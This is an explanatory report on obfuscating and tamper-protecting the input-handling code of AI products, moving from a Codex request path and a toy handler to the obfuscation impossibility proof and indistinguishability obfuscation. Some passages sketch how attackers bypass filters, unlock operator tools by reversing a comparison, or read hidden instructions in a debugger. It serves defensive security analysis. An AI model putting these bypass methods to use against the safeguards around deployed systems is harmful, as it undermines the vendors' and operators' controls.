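# Code obfuscation and tamper protection for the input-handling code of AI systems

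## What input-handling code is and how it is attacked

Code obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but is harder to understand. Vendors use it against reverse engineering, which means working out from a program's shipped form what it does or hides, and against tampering, which means changing a program or its running state so that it behaves as the attacker wants. According to *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (De Sutter, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2023), vendors usually want to keep their implementation and embedded data such as cryptographic keys secret, to stop people from removing copy protection, and to prevent cheating in multi-player games. Malware authors also obfuscate their code to keep analysts from recognising it.

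A chatbot or coding assistant consists of a model, which produces the answers, and ordinary software around it. Input-handling code is the part of that software that parses, authenticates, filters and routes requests. It may contain filter rules, access keys and instructions to the model that users never see. An outsider who could read or alter this code might bypass the filters, use tools reserved for others, or build a copy of the product. How much obfuscation can help depends heavily on where the code runs.

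### The path of a request

Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, makes a convenient example because OpenAI publishes its source code. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, follows a request through it. Suppose a user asks for a diagram in a project's README file. The client, which is the program on the user's own machine, assembles a structured message with three main fields:

- The instructions field comes from a file that the user has configured or, failing that, from text that OpenAI supplies for the particular model and bundles with the client.
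- The tools field lists what the model may call, including a shell for running commands, a web search and any tools that the user has added.
- The input field describes the permissions in force, the user's standing instructions and the current folder, and ends with the typed request.

The client then attaches an authorization header, which carries the user's credentials, and sends the whole thing to OpenAI's server.

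The server turns this message into a prompt, the text that the model reads. The server sets the order of the first three items, which are the system message, the tools and the instructions. It writes the system message, which has the highest priority, and the client supplies the other two. The model then produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If the tool is the shell, the client runs the command on the user's machine, appends the output to the conversation and sends everything back. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

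So a Codex user can read almost everything on the client side, including the bundled instructions, but can't see the system message or the server's own processing. The model's reasoning from earlier steps also passes through the client, but it is encrypted and only the server can decrypt it. Encryption works here because the client never has to use the contents. It can't protect an obfuscated program in the same way, because the program has to run on the machine of the person its code is meant to be hidden from.

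Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) is a general scheme of AI components and risks. Google's *SAIF risk map components* defines "input handling" as the components that filter, sanitize and protect against malicious inputs. This report uses "input-handling code" more broadly, to include authentication and routing. Attacks can also come through data that the user did not type. An agent's application collects both explicit instructions and contextual data from its surroundings, and Google's *Focus on Agents* names the difficulty of reliably telling trusted commands from the rest as a primary security challenge. A provider that serves its model from its own machines can keep the filters there too, but a vendor whose model runs offline on a phone or laptop has to ship the filters with it, so the user controls the entire input path.

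### An example handler

A very small invented handler is enough to illustrate most of the attacks and defences:

```
handle(request):
    if length(request) > L:
        refuse
    else if request carries token K:
        grant operator tools
    else:
        send hidden instructions + request to the model
```

Here L is a secret limit between 1 and 1,024 characters. K is a secret token of 128 random bits that the vendor gives to its own operators. The hidden instructions are text that specifies how the model should behave.

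The handler therefore holds a number, a key and a text, and they are not equally easy to protect. L has only 1,024 possible values, so an attacker can try them all. K has 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, which is too many to guess from if the vendor chose it at random. The hidden instructions also have too many possible texts to enumerate, but the handler has to pass them to the model in readable form. Anyone who can observe that step can read them, however heavily the code before it is obfuscated.

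### What attackers want and what they can see

Some attackers want to understand the logic, for instance that the handler checks length before it looks for a token. Others mainly want a secret. A competitor may want to copy all or part of the product. *A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations*, by Collberg, Thomborson and Low, observed in 1997 that Java developers worried less about wholesale copying than about a rival lifting one algorithm into its own program, and this still seems right. Litigation can handle wholesale copying, which clearly violates copyright, but the theft of one algorithm is hard to detect and hard to pursue in court. The rival also doesn't need to recover the original source, only a version that its own programmers can follow.

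Altering behaviour can take even less understanding. To open the operator tools in a copy of the handler, an attacker only has to find one comparison and reverse it, though this achieves nothing if a server checks the token again before it runs an operator tool. Finally, an attacker may look for an exploitable flaw, such as a way to make the parser skip the length check by sending a malformed request. If the vendor uses the same parser in the client and on the server, the attacker can practise on the shipped copy before attacking the server's copy, which outsiders cannot read.

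These aims call for different defences. In *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria*, De Sutter (2025) criticises the field for measuring obfuscation as though the same defences suited them all. Earlier work by Schrittwieser and others, which De Sutter cites, distinguishes between locating data, locating a function, extracting a piece of code and understanding the program. In practice, attackers tend to bypass a program's protection and seldom restore the program to clean source code.

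What attackers can do depends on their access. Software-protection researchers use the term "man-at-the-end attacker" for someone who controls the computer running the program and can inspect everything inside it, including its memory. Such an attacker can work in two broad ways.

Static analysis studies the program without running it. A disassembler translates the machine code into readable instructions, and a decompiler reconstructs something like source code. In an unprotected copy of the example handler, L would appear as a constant next to a length comparison, and the hidden instructions would appear as a plain string. Obfuscation can make this stage unreliable. De Sutter points out that after certain transformations, disassemblers disagree even about where the program's functions begin and end.

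Dynamic analysis means studying the program while it runs. A debugger can pause execution at a chosen point and show what is in memory, and tracing tools can record every instruction the processor executes. An attacker might let the handler do its own unscrambling, pause it just before it calls the model, and read the finished prompt. Reverse engineers combine static and dynamic analysis, and automated tools with manual work, correcting a decompiler's output by hand and running a fragment to see what it does.

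Someone without the code has only black-box access, which means they can send inputs and see outputs. Most outsiders have only this access to a server, but they can still learn from it. For example, they can soon find the length at which the server starts refusing requests by sending requests of different lengths. Attackers can also break into a server. Google's *SAIF Risk Map* includes the theft of model code or weights (a model's learned parameters) from storage and serving systems, tampering with deployed models, and the reconstruction of weights from very large numbers of queries. For these risks, Google lists hardened infrastructure and query rate limits as remedies, but not obfuscation.

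### Four criteria for an obfuscation

The 1997 taxonomy proposed three criteria for judging an obfuscating transformation: potency, resilience and cost. A year later, the same researchers added stealth in a paper on opaque predicates, which are tests whose outcome the obfuscator knows but an analyst cannot easily deduce. Researchers still use all four terms.

The taxonomy first defines a legal transformation. If the original program P finishes normally, the transformed program P′ must also finish and produce the same output. If P fails to terminate or stops with an error, P′ may or may not terminate. This allowance is harmless for most software but needs some care in input-handling code, which routinely receives malformed requests. If a handler rejects those requests by stopping with an error, a legal transformation could change that behavior.

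Potency is the degree to which the transformation confuses a human reader. Collberg and colleagues define it through a measure of complexity, E, such as the length of the program or the number of tests it contains:

T<sub>pot</sub>(P) = E(P′) / E(P) − 1

The transformation is potent if the result is above zero. The example handler makes two tests. If E counts tests and an obfuscator inserts four more, the potency is 6/2 − 1 = 2. This measure is too easy to satisfy, because the four new tests might be of the form "if 5 equals 2", which any simple tool will detect as never true and delete.

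Resilience covers that gap by combining the effort of writing an automatic deobfuscator with the time and memory it needs to run. The scale runs from trivial through weak and strong to full, with a separate grade, one-way, for transformations that destroy information such as variable names. De Sutter has two objections that apply to any current product. First, once somebody publishes a deobfuscator, everyone else can use it without writing any code, so the programming effort protects a vendor only until then. Second, machine-learning tools can now supply plausible variable names. These may differ from the originals, but they help a reader nearly as much as good original names would, so removing the originals gives less protection than it did in 1997.

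Stealth is how well the new code blends in with the old. *Manufacturing Cheap, Resilient, and Stealthy Opaque Constructs*, by Collberg, Thomborson and Low, gives the example of a test for whether a 512-bit integer is prime. An automatic tool may find the test very hard to resolve, but in most programs a human reader would notice it immediately. Using it to protect the token in a three-branch handler would do more harm than good, because it would show an attacker where to look. Stealth depends on the surrounding code, so the same test might go unnoticed in a cryptographic library.

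Cost is the extra running time and memory a transformation requires. On the 1997 scale, a transformation is free if it adds a constant amount, cheap if the amount grows in proportion to n, costly if it grows as a higher power of n, and dear if it grows exponentially. Cost also depends on placement, since a statement that adds no noticeable time at the top of a program can add a lot inside a loop. Input-handling code can probably tolerate more slowdown than most software because it runs once per request and then waits for a model. A slowdown that would ruin a video game may be unnoticeable next to that wait.

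The scheme's weakness is measurement. De Sutter doubts that complexity measures designed for ordinary software are informative about obfuscated code, and objects that the definitions ignore the attacker's goal. In the handler, for example, a transformation could triple the complexity of the length check and leave the hidden instructions just as exposed. De Sutter proposes eight criteria instead, including relevance, robustness and sensitivity to the program's features. De Sutter and colleagues also surveyed 571 papers on obfuscation and program analysis, and found only seven that both contributed a new technique and evaluated the countermeasures an adversary might adopt. Twenty reported experiments with people performing tasks. A claim that a method is strong therefore often means that it withstood attackers who had not yet adapted to it.

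### Secrecy and cost

Cryptographers have long distrusted security that rests on a hidden design. In 1883 August Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers, one of which was that a system should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form of this rule, that a cryptosystem's security must lie only in the choice of its keys, and designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge. Claude Shannon later shortened the principle to "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas also argues more generally that any secret could become a source of breakage, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

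The example handler only partly meets this standard. If it runs on a server, the vendor can replace a leaked token K in moments, but if K ships inside every customer's copy, the vendor has to update every copy, and the new token is open to the same attack. The filtering logic does worse, because a vendor that relies on keeping a filter's workings secret has to design a new filter once someone discovers them.

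Those who build practical protections mostly accept the principle and answer that they are doing something else. De Sutter and colleagues say outright that, with current practical methods, complete prevention is impossible against an attacker who controls the machine and has enough time and resources. The purpose is to make the attack a bad investment, by delaying it and by limiting what anyone can do with it afterwards. The argument fits in one inequality. Let C be the one-off cost of working out an attack, c the cost of repeating it on another copy, n the number of copies on which it works and g the gain from each. The attack pays when

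n × g > C + n × c

Obfuscation raises C. Giving each customer a differently obfuscated copy, which researchers call diversification, raises c or reduces n.

This answer is fair, but it applies to fewer cases than it may seem to. The attacker spends C only once. If every copy contains the same K, or if one person posts the hidden instructions online, repeating the attack takes almost no effort, and diversification cannot restore secrecy. C also falls whenever someone releases a better tool. The argument is therefore strongest for secrets that soon go out of date, such as a filter that changes every week, and for attacks that must be repeated on each machine. It is weak for a single lasting secret that is very valuable to one determined person.

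Collberg and colleagues thought the most secure approach was to keep the program, or at least its valuable part, on the vendor's server and sell its services, but that slow networks would make the program perform much worse. Network delay matters much less for an AI system whose model already runs on a server, because each request crosses the network anyway. It still matters for models that run on the device, and some code, like the part of Codex that runs shell commands, has to be where the user's files are. For code that must be shipped to users, the 1997 paper expressed the more ambitious hope that obfuscation might come to resemble public-key cryptography, in which finding large primes is easy and factoring large numbers is hard.

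## The proof that some programs cannot be obfuscated

The hope that obfuscation might work like public-key cryptography is older than the 1997 taxonomy. In ordinary secret-key encryption, the same key encrypts and decrypts a message, so nobody can publish the encryption program without giving away the key inside it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key encryption in 1976, before they had a working scheme. They argued that one could exist partly because a "one-way compiler" might translate such a program into machine code that anyone could run but nobody could understand. Cryptographers soon found other ways to build public-key encryption, and the compiler remained a guess. In 2001, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that no compiler can do this for every program. The full argument is in their 2012 journal version.

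### The virtual black box

An obfuscator, O, takes a program P and returns a new program O(P). Barak and colleagues require O(P) to compute the same function as P, and its size and running time can grow at most as some fixed power of P's. For security, O(P) must also be a virtual black box, which means that an efficient simulator can compute, by sending inputs to P and reading the outputs, whatever an efficient attacker can compute from the code of O(P).

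The simulator is there to make "learning nothing from the code" precise. It is an algorithm that never sees the code and knows only how long P is. If some simulator does as well as the attacker, then the code gave the attacker nothing beyond what black-box access would have given. In symbols, for every efficient attacker A there must be an efficient simulator S such that, for every program P,

|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S<sup>P</sup> = 1]| ≤ ε

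Here S<sup>P</sup> means S with the ability to query P, and ε is negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of P's size.

Both A and S answer with a single bit. An attacker who could output anything could output O(P), a working copy of the program, and no simulator could match that from queries alone unless the function were simple enough to learn from its outputs. A definition that allowed such answers would therefore be trivially impossible to satisfy. Barak and colleagues chose the weakest version they could, in which the attacker only has to answer one yes-or-no question about the program. Proving that this version is unachievable also rules out every stronger one.

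Of the example handler's three secrets, this ideal would hide the token K but not the limit L, which black-box access already reveals. It would also not hide the instructions if the model runs outside the obfuscated program, because the program then outputs them. Since O(P) has to run, a pirate could still copy it whole.

### A pair of programs that no obfuscator can protect

The proof starts with two small programs. Pick two secret strings, α and β, each of k random bits.

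- C outputs β if its input is α, and k zeros on any other input.
- D takes the code of another program as its input, runs that program on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β. Otherwise it outputs 0.

An attacker who can only query C and D will almost always see zeros. C returns zeros unless the input is α, and a guess has a 1 in 2<sup>k</sup> chance of being α. To get anything else from D, the attacker must submit a program that maps α to β without knowing either string, and the program's output on α has only a 1 in 2<sup>k</sup> chance of being β. After q queries, the chance of having seen a nonzero output is about q/2<sup>k</sup>. If k is 128, a trillion queries give a chance of roughly 3 in 10<sup>27</sup>.

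Someone who holds the code of both programs can also give the code of C to D as input. D runs C on α, gets β, and outputs 1. The attacker does not have to understand either program, and the attack still works if both are obfuscated, because O(C) still maps α to β and O(D) still tests whether the program it is given does so.

To derive a contradiction from this, Barak and colleagues compare C with a program, Z, that outputs zeros on every input. The attacker always runs the second program on the first and reports the result.

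| Programs supplied | Attacker with the obfuscated code | Simulator with q queries |
|---|---|---|
| C and D | reports 1 every time | reports 1 with some probability p |
| Z and D | reports 1 with probability 1/2<sup>k</sup> | reports 1 with probability within about q/2<sup>k</sup> of p |

The 1/2<sup>k</sup> in the second row covers the unlikely case that β itself is all zeros. If O were a virtual black box, the simulator would have to come within ε of the attacker in both rows. That would require

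1 − 1/2<sup>k</sup> ≤ 2ε + q/2<sup>k</sup>

For large k the left side is almost 1 and the right side is almost 0, so no such obfuscator exists.

D runs whatever program it receives, and some programs never stop, so D as described might never answer. Barak and colleagues therefore give D a time limit and make it output 0 when time runs out. An obfuscator can't defeat D by making C too slow, because the limit on slowdown requires the obfuscated copy to finish within some fixed power of C's running time. C is very quick, so the designer of D can set the time limit above that.

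### One program instead of two

So far the argument shows only that nobody can safely obfuscate two programs for the same recipient. A vendor might reply that it ships one. The next step joins C and D into a single program, F, with a switch b to choose between them:

```
F(b, x):
    if b = 0:
        output β if x = α, otherwise output k zeros
    if b = 1:
        run x, read as a program, on input α
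        output 1 if the result is β, otherwise output 0
```

Querying F is the same as querying C and D separately, so black-box access helps no more than before. An attacker who has the obfuscated F can make two copies, fix the switch at 0 in the first and at 1 in the second, and run the second with the first as its input. This completes the proof for programs that accept inputs of any length.

### Why circuits need a further idea

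Real input-handling code usually has a maximum request size. Theorists model computations of fixed size as circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of input wires. An obfuscator for unrestricted programs would also give one for circuits, so ruling out an obfuscator for circuits is the stronger result.

Running F on itself does not work with circuits. Suppose D accepts inputs of 1,000 bits. F contains D, so F has more than 1,000 input wires and takes more than 1,000 bits to describe, and its obfuscated copy may be much longer. The attacker obtains the C half by fixing a switch in that copy, so the C half is about as long as the whole copy and does not fit into D's input. When C and D were separate, the designer could widen D's input until the obfuscated C fitted. Once they are combined, widening D's input also lengthens F and therefore the C half, so no input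 width is enough.

Barak and colleagues solve this by letting the attacker test C in small pieces. They replace D with a circuit that holds α, β and an encryption key, and that offers three services:

1. Given a position i, it returns an encryption of the i-th bit of α.
2. Given two encrypted bits and a logical operation such as AND, it decrypts the bits, applies the operation, and returns an encryption of the result.
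3. Given k encrypted bits, it decrypts them and checks whether they spell β. If they do, it outputs α.

The attacker first requests an encryption of each of the k bits of α. The attacker can't read these bits but can still use them as inputs to the obfuscated circuit for C, whose gates are visible. For each gate, the attacker sends the two encrypted inputs to the second service and gets back the encrypted output. After the last gate, the attacker has an encryption of C(α), which is β, and sends it to the third service, which returns α. If k is 128 and the obfuscated circuit has a million two-input gates, the attack takes 128 + 1,000,000 + 1 queries. Each query is short enough to fit D's narrow input, however large the circuit is.

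A black-box user can call the same three services but has no circuit for C to evaluate. Evaluating some other circuit gives an encryption of that circuit's output, which will almost certainly not be β. The proof then shows that the services leak nothing by themselves by removing them one at a time. It first removes the third service, because a user without the code will almost never submit an encryption of β. Next, it replaces every answer from the second service with an encryption of 0. A user who noticed the change could tell encrypted zeros from encrypted ones, which a secure encryption scheme prevents. For the same reason, the proof can replace the encrypted bits of α with encrypted zeros. After that, nothing the user sees depends on α, so the user can only guess it.

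The argument requires secure encryption, and therefore one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. Most cryptographers believe that these exist, but nobody has proved it. Barak and colleagues remove this assumption for obfuscators that run in reasonable time. Such an obfuscator would itself provide a one-way function, since scrambling a program would be easy and recovering its secret would be hard. The proof above would then apply, so no such obfuscator can exist.

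### How much the code gives away

The attack so far extracts α. With one more component, which outputs the full description of D when given α, the attacker can rebuild the entire original source in time roughly proportional to the square of the obfuscated program's running time. The attack works on any program that computes the same function, so the weakness is in the function itself rather than in a particular method of obfuscation. The result holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time or only has to hide one bit agreed on in advance.

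Barak and colleagues extended the impossibility result to obfuscated programs that may give a wrong answer on any input with some small probability. They left open whether obfuscation is possible when the program only has to be right on most inputs drawn from a fixed distribution. Even if it is, such a program would suit input-handling code badly, because attackers deliberately send the unusual requests on which it could be wrong.

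Restricting the obfuscator to simple programs does not avoid the problem either. Under standard assumptions, such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers, a version of the counterexample fits into constant-depth circuits built from threshold gates, which check whether enough of their inputs are 1. Any class of programs too weak to contain the counterexample would also be too weak for much of cryptography. Alagic and several co-authors showed that the impossibility holds even when the obfuscator and the obfuscated program are both quantum, as Morimae, Shirakawa and Yamakawa (2025) recount in *From Worst-Case Hardness of NP to Quantum Cryptography via Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation*.

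The result also applies to code that authenticates requests, such as a client that proves its identity by signing each message with a secret key. Starting from any secure signature scheme, Barak and colleagues build a second one that is just as secure against people who see only signatures, but whose key anyone can extract from any program that produces them. They add two items to each signature. One is the output of an unobfuscatable program on the message, and the other is the signing key, masked with a random-looking string that only the source of that program reveals. Seeing signatures gives only black-box access to the unobfuscatable program, so the string stays hidden. An attacker who has a signing program, however well scrambled, can recover the unobfuscatable program's source, then the string, then the key. Barak and colleagues give similar constructions for secret-key encryption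 and for message authentication codes, which are short tags that show a message came from someone with the key.

For some secure signature schemes, the signing program leaks its key even when obfuscated. Other schemes may not have this problem, but a scheme's security and the obfuscation of its program are not enough to show that the key is safe. Diffie and Hellman's compiler has a similar limit. Public-key ciphers exist, but no general method can turn every secret-key cipher into one by scrambling its encryption program.

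### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem proves that there are programs no obfuscator can protect, but it does not rule out protecting others. Under suitable assumptions, cryptographers can obfuscate point functions, which give a special output on a single secret input, as a password check does. C is nearly a point function, but it is impossible to protect because the attacker also has D.

The example handler contains nothing like D. It never runs a request as a program and compares the result with a secret, and it does not compute on encrypted bits for its callers. An AI system that runs users' code in a sandbox is a little more like D, but it would still have to run that code on a secret input of its own to work the way D does. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether the handler can be protected, and a vendor who wants assurance that it can be needs an argument about this handler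 in particular. The theorem does show that no product can turn every program it receives into a virtual black box.

Practical obfuscation mostly aims only to delay attackers and make their work harder, and the proof does not rule that out. Cryptographers responded to the proof by looking for weaker but still precise guarantees. Barak and colleagues proposed one, indistinguishability obfuscation, in the same paper as the proof, and their counterexample does not rule it out.

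### Is the counterexample too artificial?

Barak and colleagues describe their counterexample as "somewhat contrived", and nobody would write F for any purpose other than proving the theorem. One might therefore hope that the theorem doesn't apply to any of the programs people actually want to protect.

In *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* (2005), Goldwasser and Kalai argued that more ordinary programs probably cannot be obfuscated either if the attacker has some side information, which they call auxiliary input. Under their definition, the attacker receives the obfuscated program and a string z, while the simulator receives z and black-box access to the program. The program counts as protected only if the simulator does as well as the attacker, whatever z is.

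In the motivating example, an employee, Alice, wants her assistant Bob to decrypt only her messages about travel. She gives him an obfuscated program that contains her key and decrypts a message only if its subject line is about travel. A month later she gives him a second program, containing the same key, for messages about recruiting. Each program is now side information about the other, and a guarantee about each one alone does not cover what Bob can do with both. Software vendors do much the same thing whenever they release an update. If version 2 of the example handler contains the same K as version 1, anyone who kept version 1 has side information about version 2.

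Goldwasser and Kalai distinguish this situation, in which the side information depends on the protected program, from one in which it is independent. For example, Bob might also work for Carol, who gives him a program containing a key unrelated to Alice's. An impossibility result that assumes only independent side information is harder to dismiss because the assumption is weaker.

No obfuscator can protect certain filter functions against an attacker who also holds an obfuscated copy of a second, independently chosen filter function. A filter function contains a keyed function and reveals its value at x only to a caller who also supplies a valid proof w about x. Similarly, a certification authority might sign a user's public identity only after the user shows knowledge of a secret behind it. The theorem applies when the keyed function is a pseudorandom function (one whose outputs look random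 to anyone without the key), a secure encryption algorithm or a randomized signature algorithm, provided that a pseudorandom function supplies the random choices of the last two. The condition on w must also be NP-complete, which means that checking a solution is easy but finding one is as hard as for any problem with easily checked solutions.

A point-filter function releases one secret bit to anyone who supplies a solution to a published puzzle. For side information that depends on the program, they proved that either no obfuscator can protect point-filter functions with NP-complete puzzles, or no obfuscator can protect any of the pseudorandom functions, encryption algorithms and signature algorithms just described. In 2005 they did not know which of these was true.

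The proof of the either-or result uses an idea closely related to C and D. Suppose a pseudorandom function has 128-bit outputs and its obfuscated code is one million bits long. Its outputs on 20,000 chosen inputs total 2.56 million random-looking bits, and the obfuscated code is a much shorter description of all of them. A black-box user can query all 20,000 inputs and store the answers in a table, but has practically no chance of compressing that random-looking data to less than half its length. Now suppose the side information is an obfuscated program that releases a secret bit to anyone who submits a circuit of at most a million bits that reproduces the outputs. An attacker who has the code can submit it and get the bit. A black-box user has nothing short enough to submit and, if the side information is itself well protected, cannot extract the bit from it. The side information now does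 D's job of recognizing a copy of the protected code, and the protected program can be quite ordinary.

This answers only part of the objection. Unlike F, the keyed functions are in everyday use. But in Goldwasser and Kalai's certification example, the user's secret is a square root modulo a large number. Finding such a root is not thought to be NP-complete, so the example has the form of a filter function but the theorem doesn't cover it. The side information is also tailor-made, and an attacker is unlikely to find a program that outputs a secret when given a compact copy of the vendor's code. The result is therefore strong evidence against any general guarantee, since a vendor can't list in advance everything that attackers will know, but weaker evidence that the obfuscation of a particular shipped program will fail.

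The harm from side information also depends on what the vendor does. Goldwasser and Kalai prove that any obfuscator that works for point functions still works when the side information is independent of the secret. For a check on K, this favours drawing a new random token for every release over reusing the old one, because old copies then contain nothing related to the new token.

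## Indistinguishability obfuscation and what it costs

Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), the weaker goal that Barak and colleagues proposed, requires only that if two programs have the same size and behave identically, nobody can tell which one the obfuscator started from.

Formally, an indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient randomized algorithm that takes a circuit C and returns a circuit iO(C) computing the same function. For every efficient attacker A, and every two circuits C<sub>0</sub> and C<sub>1</sub> that have equal size and compute the same function,

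|Pr[A(iO(C<sub>0</sub>)) = 1] − Pr[A(iO(C<sub>1</sub>)) = 1]| ≤ ε

where ε is again negligible. The attacker may know both circuits in full and lacks only the knowledge of which one went in. The sizes have to match because the length of the obfuscated code gives away roughly how long the original was. A vendor can meet this condition by padding the shorter circuit with gates that do nothing.

The earlier counterexample has no force here, because its programs C and Z compute different functions and iO promises nothing about such a pair.

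### A version that always exists

Inefficient iO needs no unproven assumption. The obfuscator orders all circuits from shortest to longest, with ties broken alphabetically by their written descriptions. Given a circuit C, it outputs the first circuit in this order that computes the same function. Two equivalent circuits therefore produce exactly the same output, so an attacker can't tell which one was obfuscated, and ε is zero.

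The search takes too long to be practical. A circuit with 16 input bits and 15 gates is enough to check a 16-bit token. If each gate applies one of the 16 possible two-bit operations to any two earlier wires, there are nearly 5 × 10<sup>58</sup> such circuits, and testing one for equivalence may take 65,536 runs. The search would be quick only if P equalled NP, meaning that finding a solution is never much harder than checking one. Few cryptographers believe that, and most other cryptography could be broken if it were true.

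This obfuscator also shows how little the definition requires by itself. The shortest circuit that checks for the token K compares the request with K bit by bit, so anyone could read K from its gates.

### Why iO is the best possible obfuscation

Goldwasser and Rothblum showed in 2007 that efficient iO hides any fact about the vendor's program P that another obfuscator, B, could hide with output of the same size. This holds even if nobody knows what B is or how it works.

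1. B(P) computes the same function as P. Pad P with idle gates until it is as large as B(P).
2. The padded P and B(P) now have the same size and behaviour, so no attacker can tell iO(padded P) from iO(B(P)).
3. Anyone who holds B(P) can run iO on it, so iO(B(P)) reveals nothing that B(P) did not already reveal.

Therefore, iO(padded P) hides whatever B(P) hides. The vendor only has to guess how much padding is enough. Step 3 fails for the exhaustive search because no real attacker could run that search, so it can expose a token that a better method would hide.

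"Best possible" is a relative guarantee. If every equivalent program reveals something, the obfuscated program reveals it too. In the example handler, every equivalent program refuses requests longer than L and passes the hidden instructions to the model outside, so iO protects neither the limit nor the instructions.

iO hides which of several equivalent implementations the vendor wrote. One version of the handler might check the length first, while another looks for the token first but still refuses anything longer than L. Both give the same answers, and once they are padded to the same size and obfuscated, nobody could tell which one the vendor had written. iO also hides leftover code that never affects the output.

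The handler can check the token by storing its value K and comparing it with what the user submits. It could instead store f(K), where f is a one-way function that never gives two tokens the same value, and compare that with f of the submitted token. The two versions behave identically, so an attack that extracted K from an obfuscation of the first would also have to work on an obfuscation of the second. The attacker would then have recovered K from f(K), which a one-way function prevents. iO therefore hides K even if the vendor obfuscates the first version, provided it is padded to the same size as the second.

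iO helps less against tampering. If the obfuscated handler outputs "refuse", someone who controls the surrounding application can ignore that output and send the request to the model anyway. iO also preserves any flaw in the original parser.

### From multilinear maps to well-founded assumptions

Nobody had a plausible efficient construction for twelve years, until Garg, Gentry and four co-authors published the first in 2013. A year later, *Implementing Cryptographic Program Obfuscation*, by Apon, Huang and colleagues, described the first working implementation of this approach.

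Their software first turns a program into a sequence of matrix pairs. At each step, one input bit selects a matrix from the pair. The user multiplies the selected matrices, and one corner of the product holds the output, 0 or 1. The obfuscator then scrambles the sequence by replacing each matrix B<sub>j</sub> with

R<sub>j−1</sub> B<sub>j</sub> R<sub>j</sub><sup>−1</sup>

where the R's are random invertible matrices. When the user multiplies in the right order, each R meets its own inverse and cancels.

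If the program reads an input bit twice, scrambling doesn't stop an attacker from choosing the 0 matrix the first time and the 1 matrix the second, which computes something the original program never computes. The obfuscator therefore encodes every matrix entry with a multilinear map, which lets anyone add and multiply hidden numbers and, at the end, test whether the result is zero. Each encoding has a label, and the test works only when the labels are compatible, which requires using the same value every time the program reads a given bit.

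The zero test was the weak point. In the map that Apon and colleagues used, arithmetic wraps around at a huge modulus, but a successful test returns a number too small to wrap. This gives the attacker an exact equation in the map's secret values, which is much easier to exploit than a modular one. From 2015 onward, cryptanalysts used such equations in "zeroizing" attacks that invalidated the assumption behind the 2013 construction. Repaired versions resisted attacks better. According to *Candidate Obfuscation via Oblivious LWE Sampling* (2022), several direct candidates survived fairly intense scrutiny, but none had a security proof based on a simple, falsifiable assumption.

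Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, supplied such a proof, and presented it at a leading theory conference in 2021. They assume that four things are hard or exist:

- A version of the Diffie–Hellman problem is hard in certain groups linked by a pairing, an operation that multiplies two hidden exponents once.
- Learning with errors (LWE) is hard. This means solving linear equations modulo a large number when each equation has a small random error.
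- A related problem is hard in which most equations are exact but a few are completely wrong.
- There is a pseudorandom generator in which each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits.

Cryptographers had studied all four assumptions for other reasons. The proof requires them to hold even against attackers with considerably more than polynomial time. A large quantum computer would break the pairing assumption. In 2022 the same three researchers published a version that did not require LWE.

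This result settled whether iO was plausible but did not make it faster. The usual route to iO runs through functional encryption, in which a key tied to a circuit C turns an encryption of x into C(x) and reveals nothing else about x. The obfuscated program contains keys that extend an encrypted input one bit at a time, so running the program means running the whole encryption algorithm inside a decryption for every input bit. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (Schneier on Security, 2020), Bruce Schneier called the result exciting but "not even remotely close to being practical", with simple calculations taking multiple days.

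Theorists are still weakening the assumptions that iO requires. In *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO* (August 2026), Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues constructed iO for programs that accept inputs of any length. The obfuscated versions of two programs are indistinguishable if a particular formal logic can prove the programs equivalent. Earlier constructions needed an underlying iO that resists attackers with more than polynomial time, but this one only needs an iO that resists polynomial-time attackers.

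### What the early implementations cost

Apon and colleagues obfuscated point functions, which here output 1 on a secret input and 0 on all others. They used 32 cores of a machine with a terabyte of memory and ran each experiment once.

| Input length | Time to obfuscate | Size of the result | Time to run once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 17 minutes | 1.75 GB | 58 seconds |
| 12 bits | 1 hour 21 minutes | 9.07 GB | 3 minutes 33 seconds |
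| 16 bits | 6 hours 27 minutes | 31.1 GB | 10 minutes 55 seconds |

The 16-bit function has only 15 AND gates. Their closing discussion gives slower times for it, about 9 hours to obfuscate and 3.3 hours to run, which probably date from before they sped up their code. They aimed for a low level of security, at which an attack would take about 2<sup>52</sup> steps, because it was the lowest they thought reasonable to test. At the same security level, their parameter formulas give a file of about 600 terabytes for the 128 bits of K.

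They published a 14-bit point function as a challenge. Bernstein, Hülsing, Lange and Niederhagen sped up the program and tried all 16,384 inputs, finding the secret in about 17.5 minutes on 22 machines. This doesn't break iO, because iO doesn't hide what a user can learn by running the program. The same method would reveal the limit L.

Later schemes were faster but still produced very large programs. A 2017 implementation took 23.5 minutes to obfuscate the AND of 32 input bits, and the resulting 11.6 GB program ran in 77 milliseconds. The estimate for AES, a standard cipher, was an 18-petabyte program that would take about 272 years for each run.

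### Diamond iO

The newest attempts at a usable system rely on lattices, the area of mathematics behind LWE, partly because no quantum attack on LWE is known. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) removes the repeated encryption from the method that builds obfuscation from functional encryption. Suegami is on the Machina iO team at the Ethereum Foundation.

A Diamond iO program contains one starting vector, plus two matrices for each input bit, one for 0 and one for 1. The vector encodes an encrypted copy of the circuit with a blank input. The user multiplies it by the matrix that matches each input bit in turn, which writes the input into the encoding. For a 64-bit input, 128 matrices are enough to encode all 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible inputs. The user then evaluates the encrypted circuit on the encoded input, subtracts a mask, and rounds away the accumulated errors to get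 the output. This last stage is the decryption step of functional encryption.

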